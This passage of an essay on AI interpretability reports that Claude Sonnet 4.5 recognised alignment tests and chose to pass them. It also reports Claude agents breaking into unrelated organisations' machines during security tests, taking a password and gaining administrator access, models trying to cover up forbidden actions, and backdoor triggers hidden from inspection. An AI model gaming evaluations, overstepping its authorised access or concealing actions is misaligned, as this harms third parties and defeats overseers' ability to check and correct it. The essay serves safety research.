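where n is the number of times it has continued from that question, e is how many of the new questions led to failures, and N is the number of visits to the question one step earlier. The constant β sets how much the search favours neglected questions. Take N = 20 and β = 0.5. A question with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, while one with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11. The search continues from the second question, because two attempts are too few to judge it.

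Starting from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the search found questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong 68 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 47 per cent of the time. Because the search was designed to find questions the models would fail, these aren't their ordinary error rates.

The system describes a group by comparing its typical failures with questions on the edge of the group and with similar questions the model got right, which is a sensible safeguard against overly broad descriptions. Huang, Jiang and colleagues define a failure mode as a group of failures with a common mechanism or underlying cause, but similar answers can have different causes.

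GPT-J's arithmetic shows the difficulty. An output search would soon find a group of answers that are 10 too low. Lost carries probably don't explain most of these errors, but "the model forgets to carry" would be a natural description of them. The comparison with right answers might show that this description is wrong, but it would not reveal the helix, because several circuits could produce the same pattern of answers.

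A description of the failure can still be enough in practice. A company that knows a model's sums are often off by 10 can check them with a calculator. But the company needs to know more about the cause if it wants to change the model itself.

### A failure that ordinary tests missed

The clearest case of internal methods finding what behavioural tests had missed did not require a mapping. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recount that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

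Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with recognising a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. Without that change, searching the model's outputs on the same tests would have found no failures.

Changing a model's activations can also cause bad behaviour directly, so the 8 per cent needs to be compared with the results of other changes of the same size. More realistic tests might also have revealed the problem, without access to the activations. The team used one direction and did not need to know how the model recognises a test or how later stages use that information.

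### Investigating real incidents

Unlike planted faults, real incidents come with no known answer to check findings against. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

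Anthropic found these incidents by searching transcripts. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff found that set a few weeks later, and it contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The original search missed the fourth incident because its coverage was incomplete, and a better understanding of the model would not have corrected that.

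Explaining the incidents was harder. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task. It then found another organisation's machine, took a password from a file and gained administrator access.

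The model might have known it was attacking strangers, or it might have thought the machine was part of the exercise. These two explanations would call for different remedies, even though the model's actions would look the same. The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only about 1 per cent of the blocks of reasoning it wrote during the attack. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it described the machine as a target built for the exercise 79 per cent of the time and as a real machine that was part of the exercise 21 per cent of the time, and it never called the organisation an unrelated party.

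Both pieces of evidence favour a mistaken belief as the explanation, but both rely on text the model produced. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds, they need checking against the model's activations.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, this time with internet access that it had deliberately allowed. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Investigators can learn more from these runs than from a single event because they can look for differences between the nine and the other 34.

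Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. These diagnoses are useful because they suggest what to change in training, but they are not mappings because they describe tendencies rather than stages of a network.

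### Should complete understanding remain the goal?

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding, while nearly complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view more bluntly, writing that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". The team says it can't rule out that ambitious work will succeed with more time, and it doesn't want such work to stop.

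*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing a task with a measurable result that tracks progress on a real safety problem, then trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. It recommends more complex methods only after the simple ones have failed. A team that follows this rule routinely compares every new method with a simple baseline, but it will attempt a mapping only as a last resort.

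Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team previously tried mainly to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research.

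Lindsey's first reasons are about urgency. Models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that only read text could therefore lose some of the advantage they had in the auditing comparisons.

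Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more fundamental criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have produced little insight into how AI systems behave, possibly because large models have no short explanation, as Lillicrap and Kording had also suggested. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns, including patterns in a model's activations, just as meteorologists predict storms without following individual molecules.

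The Sonnet 4.5 case fits this advice well, since one direction was enough to reveal a problem. The argument is weaker when a failure depends on a detail. For example, a large-scale pattern might not have shown how the object in a sentence leads GPT-2 small to pick the wrong name. Even if a model is too complex to explain as a whole, some of its parts may be simple enough to map.

Other critics worry that practical targets will drive out basic science. In a comment on the DeepMind post, one reader argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so researchers who pursue only work with a foreseeable benefit will miss the most important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to comparing interpretability with simple baselines. It argues that interpretability takes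 work that other methods don't require, so the research that survives is whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it explains the model.

This objection is partly right, because a method that will eventually explain a whole network may look useless when it covers only a tenth of it. But a research programme that never has to beat a baseline could fail for decades without anyone noticing. The DeepMind team says that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it relied on measures of reconstruction and learned little about whether sparse autoencoders could achieve their main purpose.

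Cammarata still thinks complete maps are attainable, partly because he finds neurons much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in his work while OpenAI and Goodfire were discussing an acquisition or partnership. This suggests commercial interest, but it isn't evidence that the maps will work.

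If neurons are as easy to interpret as he believes, the negative results for sparse autoencoders are weak evidence against his approach. The comparisons also leave out the faults for which a complete map would be most valuable, those that testing is very unlikely to trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain string of ten random letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings (26¹⁰), so trying a million per second would take around four and a half years. An output search would almost certainly miss this fault, and a monitor trained on ordinary errors probably would too. A complete mapping would have to include the part of the network that recognises the string.

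*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can hide a trigger in certain simple networks so that no efficient method can detect it, even with full access to the weights. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a trigger, so the result mainly limits what a mapping can establish about a network that someone may have tampered with.
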